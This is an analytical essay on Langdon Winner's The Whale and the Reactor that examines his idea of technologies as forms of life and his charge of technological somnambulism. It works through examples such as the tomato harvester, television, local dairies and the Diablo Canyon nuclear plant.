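# Langdon Winner's The Whale and the Reactor and the idea of technological somnambulism

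## The book and its claim that technologies are forms of life

*The Whale and the Reactor* (University of Chicago Press, 1986), by Langdon Winner, is a collection of ten essays on technology and politics. A second edition (2020) added new material. Winner argues that technologies not only serve people's purposes but also change how people live and how power works among them. He thinks modern societies let this happen with very little thought, a condition he calls technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking.

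Winner is an American political theorist, born in San Luis Obispo, California, in 1944. He took his doctorate at Berkeley. In 1977 he published *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the idea that technology has escaped human control, and in 1985 he joined Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. The Society for Social Studies of Science gave him its career award, the Bernal Prize, in 2020 (Gallagher, *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize*, 2020).

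Eight of the ten essays had already appeared in journals and edited volumes between 1980 and 1985. Winner wrote them for different occasions, so the argument builds less steadily than it would in a book planned as a whole. The first of the book's three parts sketches a political philosophy of technology. Part II is about movements that placed their hopes in some kind of technology, among them the "appropriate technology" radicals of the 1970s, who wanted to reform society by changing its tools, and the computer enthusiasts who expected an information age to bring democracy without a struggle. Part III is about how certain words, chiefly "nature", "risk" and "values", narrow public debate. That part ends with a memoir about the nuclear plant near Winner's home town.

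Throughout the book, Winner asks a question he states in the preface (p. xi of the 1986 edition), which is how people can limit technology so that it fits their best sense of who they are and of the world they want to build. He expects some readers to call this "antitechnology" and is impatient with them, because he thinks he can criticize technology without opposing it, just as a literary critic can find fault with a novel without being against literature. But the question only makes sense if technology does something to people that calls for limits. If machines were just tools, it would be enough to regulate the people who misuse them. In chapter 1, "Technologies as Forms of Life", Winner tries to show that they are more than tools.

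### The tool view

Winner opens the chapter by observing that there is almost no philosophy of technology, though he would have expected a lively one in a civilization so committed to machines. The standard *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* of 1967 had no entry for "technology". When he asked engineers about the founding principles of their discipline, the question meant nothing to them (pp. 4-5). He attributes much of this neglect to faith in progress, and the rest to a view of technology so familiar that it seems to leave nothing to discuss.

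On this view, which can be called the tool view, people either make technology or use it. Making is the work of inventors, engineers and repairmen, who care about how things work. Everyone else uses the results, and each use is brief. Someone picks up a telephone, talks, and hangs up, or boards a plane, flies somewhere, and gets off (pp. 5-6).

Winner challenges the assumption that the use of a technology is occasional and leaves everything as it was once it is over. The argument that technologies are morally neutral depends on this assumption. He does not dispute that the same knife can slice a loaf or stab a passer-by, or that any good or evil that results comes from the person holding it. If use had no lasting effects, a moral inquiry into technology would only have to look at people's purposes. Without that assumption, the inquiry also has to cover what a technology does to life between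 uses, which the example of the knife doesn't address.

Winner counters that technologies are also "powerful forces acting to reshape that activity and its meaning" (p. 6). A robot in a factory raises output, but it may also change what counts as "work" there. A new medical instrument changes what doctors do and how people think about health and sickness.

Winner explains how this happens on page 11. A technical system that includes people as working parts will run only if those people behave in certain ways, so they adjust. Their new behaviour becomes patterns of activity and expectation that are soon "second nature". People still "use" telephones, cars, electric light and computers in the ordinary sense, but by then telephony, automobility, electric lighting and computing have become forms of life, meaning that "life would scarcely be thinkable without them".

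### The crashed paper, the driver and the television

Most of the support for this comes from everyday cases. In the first, a student came to Winner's office on the day term papers were due and said his would be late because it had "crashed" that morning. Winner assumed that the argument had collapsed, as his own sometimes did, but the student had written the paper at a terminal connected to a shared minicomputer, and the machine had gone down (p. 7). Winner thought of the philosopher J. L. Austin's essay "A Plea for Excuses" and realized that he and the student were working out when a teacher ought to accept such an excuse. Some negotiations like this end up in the law. Legislators had to decide whether unauthorized access to a database is a crime, and whether taking information, which is intangible, counts as theft.

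The case is a small one, since students gave excuses for late papers long before computers and the practice of excusing people continued. But a rule within that practice changed, even for a teacher who had not been using the machine. That is hard to reconcile with the tool view, which holds that using a device concerns only the user.

The second case is imagined (pp. 8-9). Two neighbours are going the same way along a street, one walking and the other driving. The walker can stop at a shop window or pick a flower, while the driver has to treat most of what is near him as an obstacle. The driver wants to invite the walker to dinner on Saturday, so he slows down, honks, rolls down the window and shouts. The horn startles his friend, who cannot make out the words. Then a car behind starts honking, and the driver has to move on. Neither man has misused anything, and presumably nobody designed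 cars to hinder conversation. The invitation fails because of what driving ordinarily requires, so a judgment about people's purposes would miss the cause.

Winner then discusses cities such as Los Angeles, where the streets and people's habits are based on the assumption that everyone drives, and where a person on foot can cause alarm. As evidence he gives the case of Edward Lawson, whom police arrested about fifteen times on long walks and who won his case in the US Supreme Court in 1983. According to Winner's note (p. 179), the Court found a California law requiring "credible and reliable" identification unconstitutionally vague. The case is weak evidence about cars, because nothing in the ruling as he reports it shows that the police stopped Lawson because other people drove.

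Television is a better example (p. 12). None of the people who perfected it, and few of those who bought sets, meant it to be a universal babysitter, but that became one of its most common functions. Winner adds that Americans watch seven hours a day. He names no survey and does not separate the hours a household's set is on from the hours one person spends watching, but his argument doesn't depend on the number. No one person can decide to live in a society without television, though Winner agrees with defenders of free choice that, in a trivial sense, anyone can turn off the TV. Television had become what people talked about at work and at school, and those conversations went on even if a family switched off its set.

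### What Winner takes from Wittgenstein and Marx

The phrase "form of life" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein argued against the idea that language is mainly for naming things, since people do many other things with words, such as giving orders, guessing riddles and making up stories. He called these "language games" and said that speaking is part of an activity, or of a form of life. Winner argues that common sense reduces technology to its use, much as philosophers had reduced language to naming, and that understanding either one requires looking at the surrounding activity (pp. 11-12).

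Because of this parallel, Winner expects that if machines become part of how people live, people will describe themselves in the vocabulary of machines. By the mid-1980s he could hear them say things like "I'm not programmed for that" (p. 16). Old human routines also shape how people use and program computers. People are used to asking a question and waiting for an answer, and they expect the same of a computer, so some programmers had the machine say "Hello" at login. Winner considered some claims about artificial intelligence premature and thought they were persuasive largely because of such expectations (p. 14). Longo and Coeckelbergh emphasize this two-way influence in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (2026). They argue that philosophers of technology have missed it by reading Winner's more famous essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", in isolation.

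Winner takes from Karl Marx the idea that people who change the shape of material things also change themselves. Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in *The German Ideology* that a way of producing is "a definite mode of life" as well as a means of physical survival. Someone with access to woodworking tools can develop the qualities that carpentry requires, and someone with instruments can become a musician. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks on political economy, Marx expected rising productivity to reduce the labour that society needs and so make room for a "rich individuality", but he thought capitalism thwarted this promise (p. 15). Marx sets the ordinary practices that Wittgenstein attends to in a long history of production and class.

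Winner finds neither Wittgenstein nor Marx sufficient, because he thinks both end in acceptance. Wittgenstein held that forms of life are "the given", which people have to accept, and that philosophy "leaves everything as it is". As advice about technology, that amounts to "little more than a passive traditionalism" (p. 16). Marx wanted to change the world, but he expected history to bring about the change. He and Engels scoffed at the utopians and anarchists who thought moral principles could steer industrial development, and most later Marxists attacked capitalism while welcoming technological expansion without reservation. Winner finds this almost as lethargic as Wittgenstein's position (pp. 16-17).

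The charge against Wittgenstein seems too harsh. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark that new language games arise while others become obsolete and people forget them. So what people have to take as given at one time can later change. Winner later took a warmer view of Wittgenstein. In *Technological Investigations* (2018), he says Wittgenstein's writings offer possibilities for "fresh insight and even some practical alternatives", particularly where computing is spreading fast.

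Winner keeps from both philosophers the observation that people remake their common world every day by working and dealing with one another, and that it would fall apart if they stopped (p. 17). This gives "making" a wider sense than it had on the tool view. Engineers make devices, but everyone who uses the devices helps make the roles and expectations that come with them. Winner's closing question, about what kind of world people are making as they make things work, therefore applies to everyone.

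### Is a form of life more than a widespread habit?

Winner concedes that some innovations are more or less innocuous and that many bring only trivial changes (p. 17). He also says that most of the transformations that follow innovation are "variations of very old patterns" (p. 13). Parents have always had to keep small children busy, for instance, and cartoons are a new way to do it. He counts human flight as altogether new and leaves open whether computer programming is. He says an innovation deserves questions in advance when people's activities change substantially and society invests substantial resources (pp. 17-18), but he gives no measure of either.

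Winner's stated criterion for a form of life, that life would scarcely be thinkable without the technology, is too strict for some of his own examples. He lists pocket calculators, processed foods and powerful cleaning chemicals among the things that have become part of "our very humanity" (p. 12). Using a pocket calculator had become a common habit by 1986, but plenty of readers could remember managing without one.

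The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who writes about forms of life in general, offers a better test. As Susen (2022) explains in *Between forms of life and immanent criticism*, Jaeggi distinguishes forms of life from habits. A form of life is a cluster of practices that a group shares, with norms about how to behave, whereas a habit can belong to one person and stand alone. Someone who changes a personal habit usually goes on living within the same form of life. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notice of Jaeggi's *Kritik von Lebensformen* adds that people can give up a lifestyle easily, but that forms of life are resilient because they supply default ways of acting.

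Driving in Los Angeles passes this test. It is tied to street layout, traffic law and expectations about who ought to be on the pavement at night, and a resident who sells the car still lives in a city arranged for drivers. Television in the 1980s comes close for a similar reason. The pocket calculator probably fails, since a person who goes back to pencil and paper loses some time but faces few other demands. The crashed paper looks like a new rule within an existing form of life, that of the university. So the concept does identify a distinct category, though a narrower one than Winner's own list suggests.

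The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Jaeggi leaves unclear what exactly is resilient in a form of life: people's attitudes, their actions, or the connection between the two. The same objection applies to Winner, and it matters in practice for someone looking for limits. If people in a city keep driving because of its roads, reform means rebuilding them, but if they drive mostly because of what they expect, something much cheaper might work.

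Winner half admits that his borrowing from Wittgenstein is loose. He says the concept's "suggestiveness" matters for his purposes, not its "ultimate philosophical status" (pp. 11-12). He also declines to say whether forms of life are natural to all human beings or are cultural conventions that change with time and place, and refers readers to the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. But he cannot really stay neutral on that question, because if biology fixed a single form of life for the whole species, the telephone could not create a new one.

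Here Hacker supports Winner, arguing from Wittgenstein's texts and manuscripts that the notion of a form of life is mainly cultural and that there are many human forms of life. The rest of Hacker's account fits Winner less well. The phrase occurs only three times in the *Investigations* proper, and Hacker calls it a "surface ornament" on a larger view of language. It usually refers to the way of living of a whole culture or epoch, while Winner assigns one to each major technology. A manuscript remark that equates forms of life with "regular ways of acting" is closer to what Winner needs. Hacker is sure that the Elizabethans did not share the present form of life, but he thinks there is no context-free answer to whether all English-speaking peoples share one today. He adds that Wittgenstein did not need such an answer, but Winner needs something like it to say that a technology has made a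 new world.

Coeckelbergh and Funk (2018), in *Wittgenstein as a Philosopher of Technology*, try to give Winner's borrowing from Wittgenstein better support. They start from a passage where Wittgenstein compares words to the hammer, pliers and glue in a toolbox, and they reverse the comparison, arguing that tools, like words, get their meaning from use within a shared practice. A word processor is for producing text, but it would have no function in a culture without writing. This account is more systematic than anything in Winner's chapter, and Longo and Coeckelbergh say that Winner never developed this structural side of his idea.

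The toolbox argument, however, mainly explains how an existing practice gives a device its meaning. Winner also holds that the device then remakes the practice. This is a causal claim about particular machines in particular places, and no reading of Wittgenstein could establish it. He has to support it with cases like the street and the television set, each of which needs its own evidence.

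## The charge of technological somnambulism

Winner uses "technological somnambulism" to mean that people willingly remake the conditions of human life without examining what they are making (p. 10). Everyone who uses a technology helps to make the form of life around it, but Winner thinks people seldom argue about which forms of life they want. They ask whether a new device meets a need, is more efficient than the old one, makes a profit or is convenient. They discover the wider significance of the choice later and call it a side effect, as if they had signed a contract and read the terms afterwards. In his account, modern societies have used technology in this way to change people's habits, their ideas of space and time and their political boundaries, all "without appearing to do so" (p. 9).

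Winner uses the word "somnambulism" to separate his view from technological determinism, the thesis that technical innovation is the basic cause of social change and leaves people little choice. He finds determinism too sweeping, because genuine choices come up as technologies develop. His own view depends on evidence that a society could have taken another path, since there is no point in waking people who could not have acted differently. The same evidence counts against determinism. He suggests, however, that popular belief in determinism helps keep people asleep. When freeways and tract houses came to San Luis Obispo after the war, residents said "You can't stop progress" and behaved like spectators (p. 172).

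### Where the term comes from

The term appears in *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983), the essay that became chapter 1, but Winner had already used it in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). There he wrote that "somnambulism (rather than determinism)" marks the politics of technology on the left, right and centre alike (p. 324). He argued that new technologies were giving society a constitution, and that the public was paying as little attention as if the American founders had slept through their convention in 1787. He also compared people's involvement with technical systems to the sleepwalker in *The Cabinet of Dr. Caligari* (p. 330), a German silent film about a showman who sends a sleepwalker out to kill. Unlike the one in the film, the sleepwalkers in *The Whale and the Reactor* mostly seem to act without anyone directing them.

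The 1977 book also contains a related idea, technological drift, in which many technologies, each developed for narrow reasons, interact in ways nobody anticipated and carry society off course (pp. 88-89). Somnambulism concerns how much thought people give to the course they take, so a society could drift without it if nobody could have foreseen the effects. Winner suspected that people partly wanted to drift. They counted on inventions to do more good than anyone had planned, put up with the accompanying harm, and called the result progress (pp. 97-99).

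The media theorist Marshall McLuhan had written about somnambulism earlier still, in *Understanding Media* (1964). He quoted David Sarnoff, the head of the broadcasting company RCA, who said that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that their value depends on how people use them. McLuhan called this "the voice of the current somnambulism". Winner makes the same complaint about the tool view, but McLuhan's explanation was psychological. He thought people numb themselves against the shock of intense new experience, and that for many the numbness lasts a lifetime. He also held that technology alters perception "without any resistance", whatever people's opinions are, and that only the serious artist can meet it safely. Winner thinks ordinary citizens could do better by discussing what they are about to build, so he treats the sleepwalking as a political failure.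 He discussed McLuhan's work in 1977, but his notes to chapter 1 do not mention it.

A closer precedent may be *Social Sleepwalkers* (1974), a monograph by the sociologist William Friedland on scientific and technological research in California agriculture. Winner cites it in a note about jobs lost in the tomato industry (pp. 180-181), not as the source of his idea, so any influence is a guess. In a UC Santa Cruz article about Friedland (2005), an admirer recalled that everyone accepted that bigger was better until he asked, "Better for whom?"

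### The argument and the tomato harvester

Winner never sets his argument out in steps, but it seems to need these:

1. Major technologies remake forms of life.
2. By doing so they settle public questions, much as laws do.
3. People have the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it.
4. At that point they judge it only by need, efficiency, profit and convenience.

If all four hold, people are settling public questions without treating them as public, and doing so when they could most easily choose something else.

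The comparison with laws comes from chapter 2, where Winner says that innovations resemble "legislative acts or political foundings" because they set up an order that can last for generations (p. 29). He thinks choice shrinks after a technology is introduced, because early decisions become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. Some of these decisions are about whether to adopt the technology at all, and others are about its design. He cites the historian David Noble's work on two ways of automating machine tools that used similar components but affected the relative power of managers and workers differently (p. 28).

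His fullest example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s on (p. 26). The machine goes down a row once, cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and loads it into containers that hold up to twenty-five tons. Hand pickers went through the same field three or four times, leaving unripe tomatoes for later. Because the machine handles the fruit roughly, researchers bred tougher tomatoes, which had less taste.

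Studies in California estimated that the tomato harvester saved $5 to $7 a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, and a grower saving $5 a ton had to harvest 10,000 tons to recover that much, so the harvester suited only large growers. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although total production rose. By the late 1970s, according to the estimate Winner uses, mechanization had eliminated 32,000 jobs. Judged only by need, efficiency and profit, the harvester was a success, and nobody applying those tests had to ask what would happen to the small growers or the pickers.

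Some of this change probably had another cause. Friedland and Barton (1975), in *Destalking the Wily Tomato*, trace the upheaval in tomato growing to the end of the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms on temporary contracts. Growers who lost that labour had a reason to mechanize apart from the machine's attractions. Winner does not mention the programme, and his figures do not show how many small growers would have gone out of business anyway. The price of the harvester still explains why large growers were better able to adapt.

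Winner blames a long-standing pattern in which research at public agricultural colleges tended to favour large companies, rather than a plot. As far as he knew, nobody had alleged a plot, and Friedland and Barton cleared the original developers of any wish to concentrate the industry (p. 27). Each person involved could do a reasonable job and still help produce a result that nobody had debated.

There is some evidence that the university was not studying the social impact of its research. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* reports that a spokesman for the United Farm Workers union asked California legislators for a moratorium on research that displaced labour until someone had studied its social impact. The university's vice-president for agricultural sciences admitted that none of its 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing the impact of its research, and said that their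 main concern was producing food and fibre. According to Science for the People, farm workers later sued to stop the university from spending public money on research that would reduce farm employment. The university replied that, by their reasoning, it would have to give up all research with any potential practical use (Winner, p. 27).

Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago, an example Winner takes from the historian Robert Ozanne (p. 24), is a very different case. In the mid-1880s the company installed pneumatic moulding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and the company abandoned them after three years. But unskilled men could run them, and Cyrus McCormick II wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men", by which he meant the skilled workers who had organized a union. By the time the company abandoned the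 machines, the union was gone. McCormick bought the machines for their social effects, so neither efficiency nor sleepwalking, at least on his part, can explain the purchase.

### Why technology assessment comes too late

Social scientists had already tried to wake people up through technology assessment, research that predicts or measures a technology's effects on society. Winner grants that this research brought neglected things to light, but he objects that it treats the new technology as a cause and everything afterwards as an "impact" (p. 10). Researchers who work this way assume that the cause has already occurred or will occur whatever anyone does. Winner compares this to being run over by a bulldozer and then getting up to "carefully measure the treadmarks". Forecasts are made earlier, but people who forecast that computers will revolutionize schooling usually imply that parents and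 teachers will just have to adapt (pp. 10-11).

In 1977 Winner had given a political reason for the lateness. In American democracy, people are supposed to notice that something affects them, organize into interest groups and bargain. The effects of a new technology may take hold before people know they have an interest to defend, and by then they can ask for little more than compensation (p. 89). He called this "barndoor closure", after shutting the barn door once the horses have left. He also quoted a National Academy of Sciences report on technology assessment whose panel denied any intention to "curb or restrain" technology (p. 99). An assessor who found that a technology would damage a community could therefore recommend adjusting it but not refusing it.

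This is a fair complaint about that kind of assessment, but not about assessment in general. Winner himself wants people to question major innovations in advance, which requires predictions. The farm workers' union also wanted predictions, and it wanted the research halted while someone made them. Winner's real objection is to studies by people who have no power to reject an innovation.

### The X-ray machine and the dairies

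In the last chapter Winner describes growing up in San Luis Obispo in the 1950s and calls the people there, himself included, "technological somnambulists" (p. 169). Some of his examples are really about missing information. When his parents bought him shoes, he would look at the bones in his feet through a fluoroscope, a commercial X-ray machine, sometimes for minutes. The machines ran at too high an intensity, nothing limited the length of the exposure, and they were little help in fitting shoes. Manufacturers also put the antibacterial agent hexachlorophene in ordinary soap for years. In the early 1970s researchers linked it to infant deaths in France and to brain abnormalities in monkeys, and in 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration restricted it to prescription products (p. 170).

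Winner attributes much of the sleepwalking to "pure innocence and ignorance", which fits these cases well. The customers lacked a fact about their own safety. Anyone who knew it could object to the shoe-shop machine on safety grounds alone, without having a view about what kind of world people should be making.

Winner also tells the story of the local dairies (pp. 172-174). Milk used to arrive at the door in glass bottles with cream on top, and the newspaper reported when a local cow broke the butterfat record. In the mid-1950s Foremost Dairies, which had recently bought several local firms, advertised on television with a smiling cartoon cow that ran on wheels and whistled like a locomotive. Winner was "completely thrilled". Soon afterwards dairying in the area changed for good, and nobody seemed clear why. Large plants now separated milk into its components and recombined them into different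 products, which came in throwaway cardboard containers.

Winner agrees that the new system was efficient and healthful. He complains that the milk lost something in taste and texture, and that a way of life disappeared without the town discussing whether to keep it. More safety testing would not have prevented these losses, so the dairies are a purer case of somnambulism than the X-ray machine. But the evidence for this case is thin. Winner was about ten or eleven when he saw the advertisement, and he might not have known what the dairy farmers or their customers had discussed.

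### Could anyone have known?

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, it is so much a part of the economy and of daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Winner agrees that choice is widest at the start. But if that is also when people know least, those who judge a device by need and profit may be using the only information they have. Winner's own example of television supports this objection. He says that in the 1930s people would have laughed at a forecast of seven hours' viewing a day (p. 12), so it is hard to see what asking about its effects in advance would have achieved.

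Winner had answered part of this before Collingridge's book came out. In 1977 he accepted that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action, and he cited Solon, Machiavelli and Hannah Arendt to show that this has always been true (pp. 93-97). But he thought people could have foreseen many of the consequences they called unintended, such as rising noise in cities, if they had tried. "Unintended" often meant only that nobody had planned to prevent them (p. 97). He also suggested building technologies that stay flexible and that non-experts can understand, so that mistakes do not become permanent (p. 326). He offered this without much confidence and admitted that it sounded utopian.

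These replies work for the harvester, because anyone who knew the price of the machine and the size of the picking crews could have worked out roughly who would lose. The replies don't work nearly as well for television, where the important change was in how families used the set once they had it. Keeping a design flexible would help only if people noticed the change and were still willing to give something up. The charge of sleepwalking therefore seems fair only where an ordinary inquiry at the time would have found the main effects, which excludes some of Winner's favourite cases.

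### Who was asleep?

McCormick was plainly awake, and so was Foremost, which knew what it was buying. If the most powerful people know what they are doing, describing society as asleep may make a conflict of interests look like general absent-mindedness. Winner partly concedes this. He writes that the people involved in technical decisions have unequal power and "unequal levels of awareness" (pp. 28-29), which is hard to reconcile with his 1977 statement that somnambulism affects all political camps equally. He also says that the businessmen, professionals and politicians who direct technical change usually think about its wider meaning last, if at all (p. 172). So he could reply that they are aware only of their own advantage. That reply fits the developers of the harvester, whose aim was to pick tomatoes. It fits McCormick poorly, because he intended the wider effect, the destruction of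 the union.

Many other people were awake too. La Porte and Metlay (1974), two researchers at Berkeley, saw growing uneasiness about technology in the debates over supersonic airliners and the energy crisis, though they still called the public "generally acquiescent". Winner himself mentions disputes over pesticides, food additives, highways, dams and reactors (p. 27). He answers in the preface that people in such debates thoroughly examine only efficiency and risk, and push deeper questions aside (p. x). He has a point, but it makes the charge hard to test. If people who argue for years about a dam still count as asleep because they argue about the wrong things, then "asleep" just means not sharing Winner's concerns.

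Other people know the risks of a technology and accept them. Winner describes consumers who want artificial sweeteners in their coffee whatever the studies show about cancer, and he complains that they have grown used to benefits without expecting drawbacks (p. 171). Some of them may be fooling themselves, but a person who has heard the warning and uses the sweetener anyway has made a decision. Winner's remarks about television offer a better reply, since one household cannot abolish television by switching off its own set. Similarly, someone who buys a carton of milk because it is cheap is not voting to end doorstep delivery, even if enough such purchases do end it. Individual consent to a product is therefore not the same as public consent to the change that follows. But the public might still have agreed to the change, and Winner gives no evidence of what people in San Luis Obispo would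 have said if someone had asked them.

### Can a sleepwalker be responsible?

The metaphor also complicates Winner's conclusion. Zachary Loeb, in *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, a review of the second edition, points out that a sleepwalker is unaware of what he is doing and so is not truly responsible for it. Yet Winner ends chapter 1 by saying that "we must admit our responsibility for what we are making" (p. 18). Loeb takes him to mean that sleepwalking is no excuse. That is surely the right reading, but it doesn't explain why sleepwalking is no excuse.

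Winner does not deal with this in the chapter, though he could point out that he describes people as sleepwalking "willingly", which real sleepwalkers do not do. His earlier book contains material for a fuller reply in its discussion of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, whose hero makes a living creature, refuses to think about what he has done and puts all his energy into forgetting it (p. 313). Victor Frankenstein does not foresee the deaths that follow, but he is to blame for them because he chose not to look. Winner thinks technology in general encourages this. People want to use things without bothering about how they work or where they came from, and he calls technology a "license to forget" (p. 315).

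On this view, people are responsible for what they failed to notice if they could have found out and could reasonably have been expected to try. The charge still holds, but not everyone in Winner's "we" is equally to blame. A boy looking at his feet in a shoe shop bears no blame, while the people who sold the machine may bear a good deal. In the case of the harvester, the university had public money and 1,500 agricultural scientists, none of whom were studying what their work did to farm communities. It was much better placed to find out than the pickers who lost their jobs.

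## Diablo Canyon and the search for limits

The nuclear power plant at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast near San Luis Obispo, gives the book its title and draws its harshest judgment. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that protests and political battles have gone on since the plant was proposed in 1963, so Californians did not sleepwalk through its construction. Winner thinks these disputes were too narrow. In the title essay, which he first published in 1980 and later updated for the book, he tries to say what they left out.

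### The bus tour and the whale

On holiday in his home town, Winner followed a sign to a "Nuclear Tourist Information Center" and ended up on a tour bus run by the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), which was building the Diablo Canyon plant (pp. 164-165). The guide remarked that the local Buddhist church did not look very oriental. Winner knew that Japanese residents had worked and saved for fifteen years to build it after their release from the wartime camps. The guide praised the jobs the reactor would bring, then proudly pointed out an automated cement factory that one man could run. The bus had to take the bends slowly because PG&E had laid the road flat so that trucks carrying heavy reactor parts would not tip over.

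From the last hill, Winner saw a huge brown block and two white domes beside a small cove, with two tall rocks just offshore. Farther out, in line with the reactor and one of the rocks, a grey whale surfaced, spouted and disappeared.

Winner compares this moment with one the American historian Henry Adams described in "The Virgin and the Dynamo". At the Paris exposition of 1900, Adams stood in front of a forty-foot dynamo and began to feel it "as a moral force", much as early Christians had felt the Cross (p. 166). Adams went on to propose a law of acceleration in history. Winner says he drew a more modest conclusion from his own experience, that his interest in technology came from his childhood, when he was caught between things as they had always been and things as they were becoming (p. 168).

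A few pages later, though, he does propose a pattern, that technology "goes where it has never been" (p. 174). People use up one place and move on to another, unspoiled one. He connects this with reverse adaptation, his term for reshaping things to suit the technical means available. Human needs change this way too (p. 170). Advertisers, for example, alter what people want to match what companies can supply, and political campaigns use the same techniques (p. 48).

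Winner also had a personal reason to distrust official calculations. In the mid-1960s he spent two summers as a student intern at the Pentagon, where a colonel told him he would become a "systems analyst". He concluded that much of the modelling there served to make politically convenient decisions about the Vietnam War look scientific (p. 168).

### The standard objections and the verdict

In 1986, any critic of nuclear power could have made many of Winner's objections to the plant (pp. 175-177). It might have an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It would release low-level radiation and warm the sea around it, and nobody had a coherent plan for storing its long-lived waste. It had cost $5.5 billion, ten times the original estimate, not counting the eventual cost of dismantling it. PG&E had chosen the site partly because studies indicated that it was one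 of the few places on the coast free from earthquakes, and some environmental groups had approved it for that reason. Geologists later found an active fault just offshore.

Better engineering or a better site might have met most of these objections, but Winner's verdict doesn't depend on them. He writes that the plant on that beach is "simply a hideous mistake", and that PG&E should never have put it there, whatever the cost-benefit calculations showed (p. 176). Colleagues often advised him to say something milder, such as that society risked losing something it might later miss. He thought this was wrong because the plant had already been built and had already done the damage.

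In the early 1980s the police arrested several thousand demonstrators at the gates. The protests dwindled after the plant got its licence, though some citizens' groups promised to go on fighting it in court (p. 177).

Two years after his visit, Winner gave a lecture in San Luis Obispo and proposed that the community take over the plant before it started up and turn the site into a public park, as a monument to the nuclear age. Parents could bring their children for picnics, he suggested, and remember when people had finally come to their senses. Nobody took him seriously. The proposal fits his verdict poorly, because it would have dealt with the dangers of running a reactor but not the insult of having one there, since the domes would still have been on the beach.

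### Inherently political technologies

Winner also objects that Diablo Canyon is "a prime example of an inherently political technology" (p. 175). As he explains in chapter 2, many technologies can have quite different political effects depending on how people design and arrange them. An inherently political technology lacks this flexibility, so the decision that matters is whether to adopt it at all (p. 38).

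Winner takes an early version of the argument from Friedrich Engels's essay "On Authority" (1872). Engels told anarchists that workers in a cotton mill would need strict discipline even after a revolution, because the steam engine would still set the timing of their work (p. 30).

Winner separates several claims that writers on this subject tend to mix up (pp. 32-33). One is that a technology *requires* certain social conditions and in practice cannot work without them. Plato, for example, thought that ships needed a single captain and an obedient crew. A weaker claim is that a technology is *strongly compatible* with certain conditions. Supporters of solar energy said that it suited democracy because communities could understand and manage small local systems, but not that it required democracy.

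The conditions can also be internal, like the relations between people inside the mill that Engels was writing about, or external, like those the solar advocates described in the society around the equipment. The distinction matters because a strict hierarchy inside a plant doesn't by itself make the surrounding country less free.

The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example of an internal requirement. It is so lethal that a rigid chain of command has to control it, whatever kind of government owns it (p. 34). He says that democracies must try to keep the habits of this command structure from spreading to the rest of politics, which implies that he doesn't think the spread is inevitable.

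His example of an external effect is plutonium. Reactors produce it as a by-product, and one proposal in the 1970s was to recycle it as fuel when uranium ran short. Terrorists or criminals might then steal it. Winner feared that governments would respond with background checks, wiretapping, informers and even emergency measures under martial law, and that these would affect ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers (p. 37). He relies on a 1975 law review article by Russell Ayres, who argued that if someone stole plutonium, the case for "turning the country upside down" to recover it would be overwhelming.

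Winner accepts that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense, since people make these systems and keep them going (p. 38). But he thinks that once the plants exist, people readily find reasons to adapt society to them and dismiss anyone who objects as a dreamer.

When Winner applies these ideas to Diablo Canyon, he moves quickly from the inside of the plant to society as a whole. He says the plant needs authoritarian management and tight security, and so people who have to live with nuclear power "become increasingly well policed" (p. 175). In chapter 2 he supports that step with the danger of stolen plutonium, which would be much greater if the industry shipped plutonium as fuel. He doesn't show that an ordinary uranium reactor has the same effect.

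### Which limits people will accept

Chapter 3 contains Winner's general account of limits. He lists five grounds on which many people are willing to consider limiting a technology (pp. 50-51):

1. It threatens public health or safety.
2. It threatens to exhaust a vital resource.
3. It degrades the air, land or water.
4. It threatens species or wilderness that people ought to preserve.
5. It causes exaggerated social stresses and strains.

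Winner considers these valid but much too narrow. Some of his colleagues were studying electronic funds transfer, which was then new. They had found that it could shift power from small banks to large ones and that it raised serious privacy problems, and they asked him how to get policy makers to pay attention. He suggested they try to show that heavy exposure to electronic funds transfer "causes cancer in laboratory animals" (p. 51). The joke exaggerates a little, since loss of privacy might count as a social strain under his fifth heading, but a shift of power between banks is harder to fit under any of the headings.

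Winner also wants people to ask whether a technology fits the kind of society they want to build, a question he raises in his preface (p. 52). Citizens or their representatives would examine the conditions a proposed system would create, including who would gain and lose power and whether the result would be compatible with equality, social justice and the common good (pp. 55-56). They would change the design where they could, and reject the technology altogether if it was inherently political in an unfriendly way. This would require institutions in which experts and citizens regularly met face to face, but he does not describe what one would look like.

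Winner's worked example is solar electricity, which engineers could build as large central farms, neighbourhood systems or rooftop systems (pp. 56-57). He leans towards whichever design spreads control most widely, even if it does not give the cheapest power. He criticizes Amory Lovins, a leading advocate of small-scale energy, for reassuring readers that the socially better system was also the cheaper one, and asks what Lovins would have said if it had cost more (p. 54). This is a good question, but Winner doesn't fully answer it himself. He says he would not ask anyone to make "exorbitant economic sacrifices", so he too would give up the social advantages at some price, but he never says roughly what that price is.

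### Why he avoids "risk" and "values"

In chapter 8 Winner argues that people who want limits usually harm their own case when they talk about "risk". A deep pit beside the path where children walk to school is a hazard, and everyone agrees that someone should fill it or fence it off (p. 142). A risk is something a gambler or an investor takes in the hope of gain. People who call pollution a risk therefore concede at the start that it brings some benefit, and that those in danger share in it (p. 149). People then argue about the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it, and meanwhile nobody acts.

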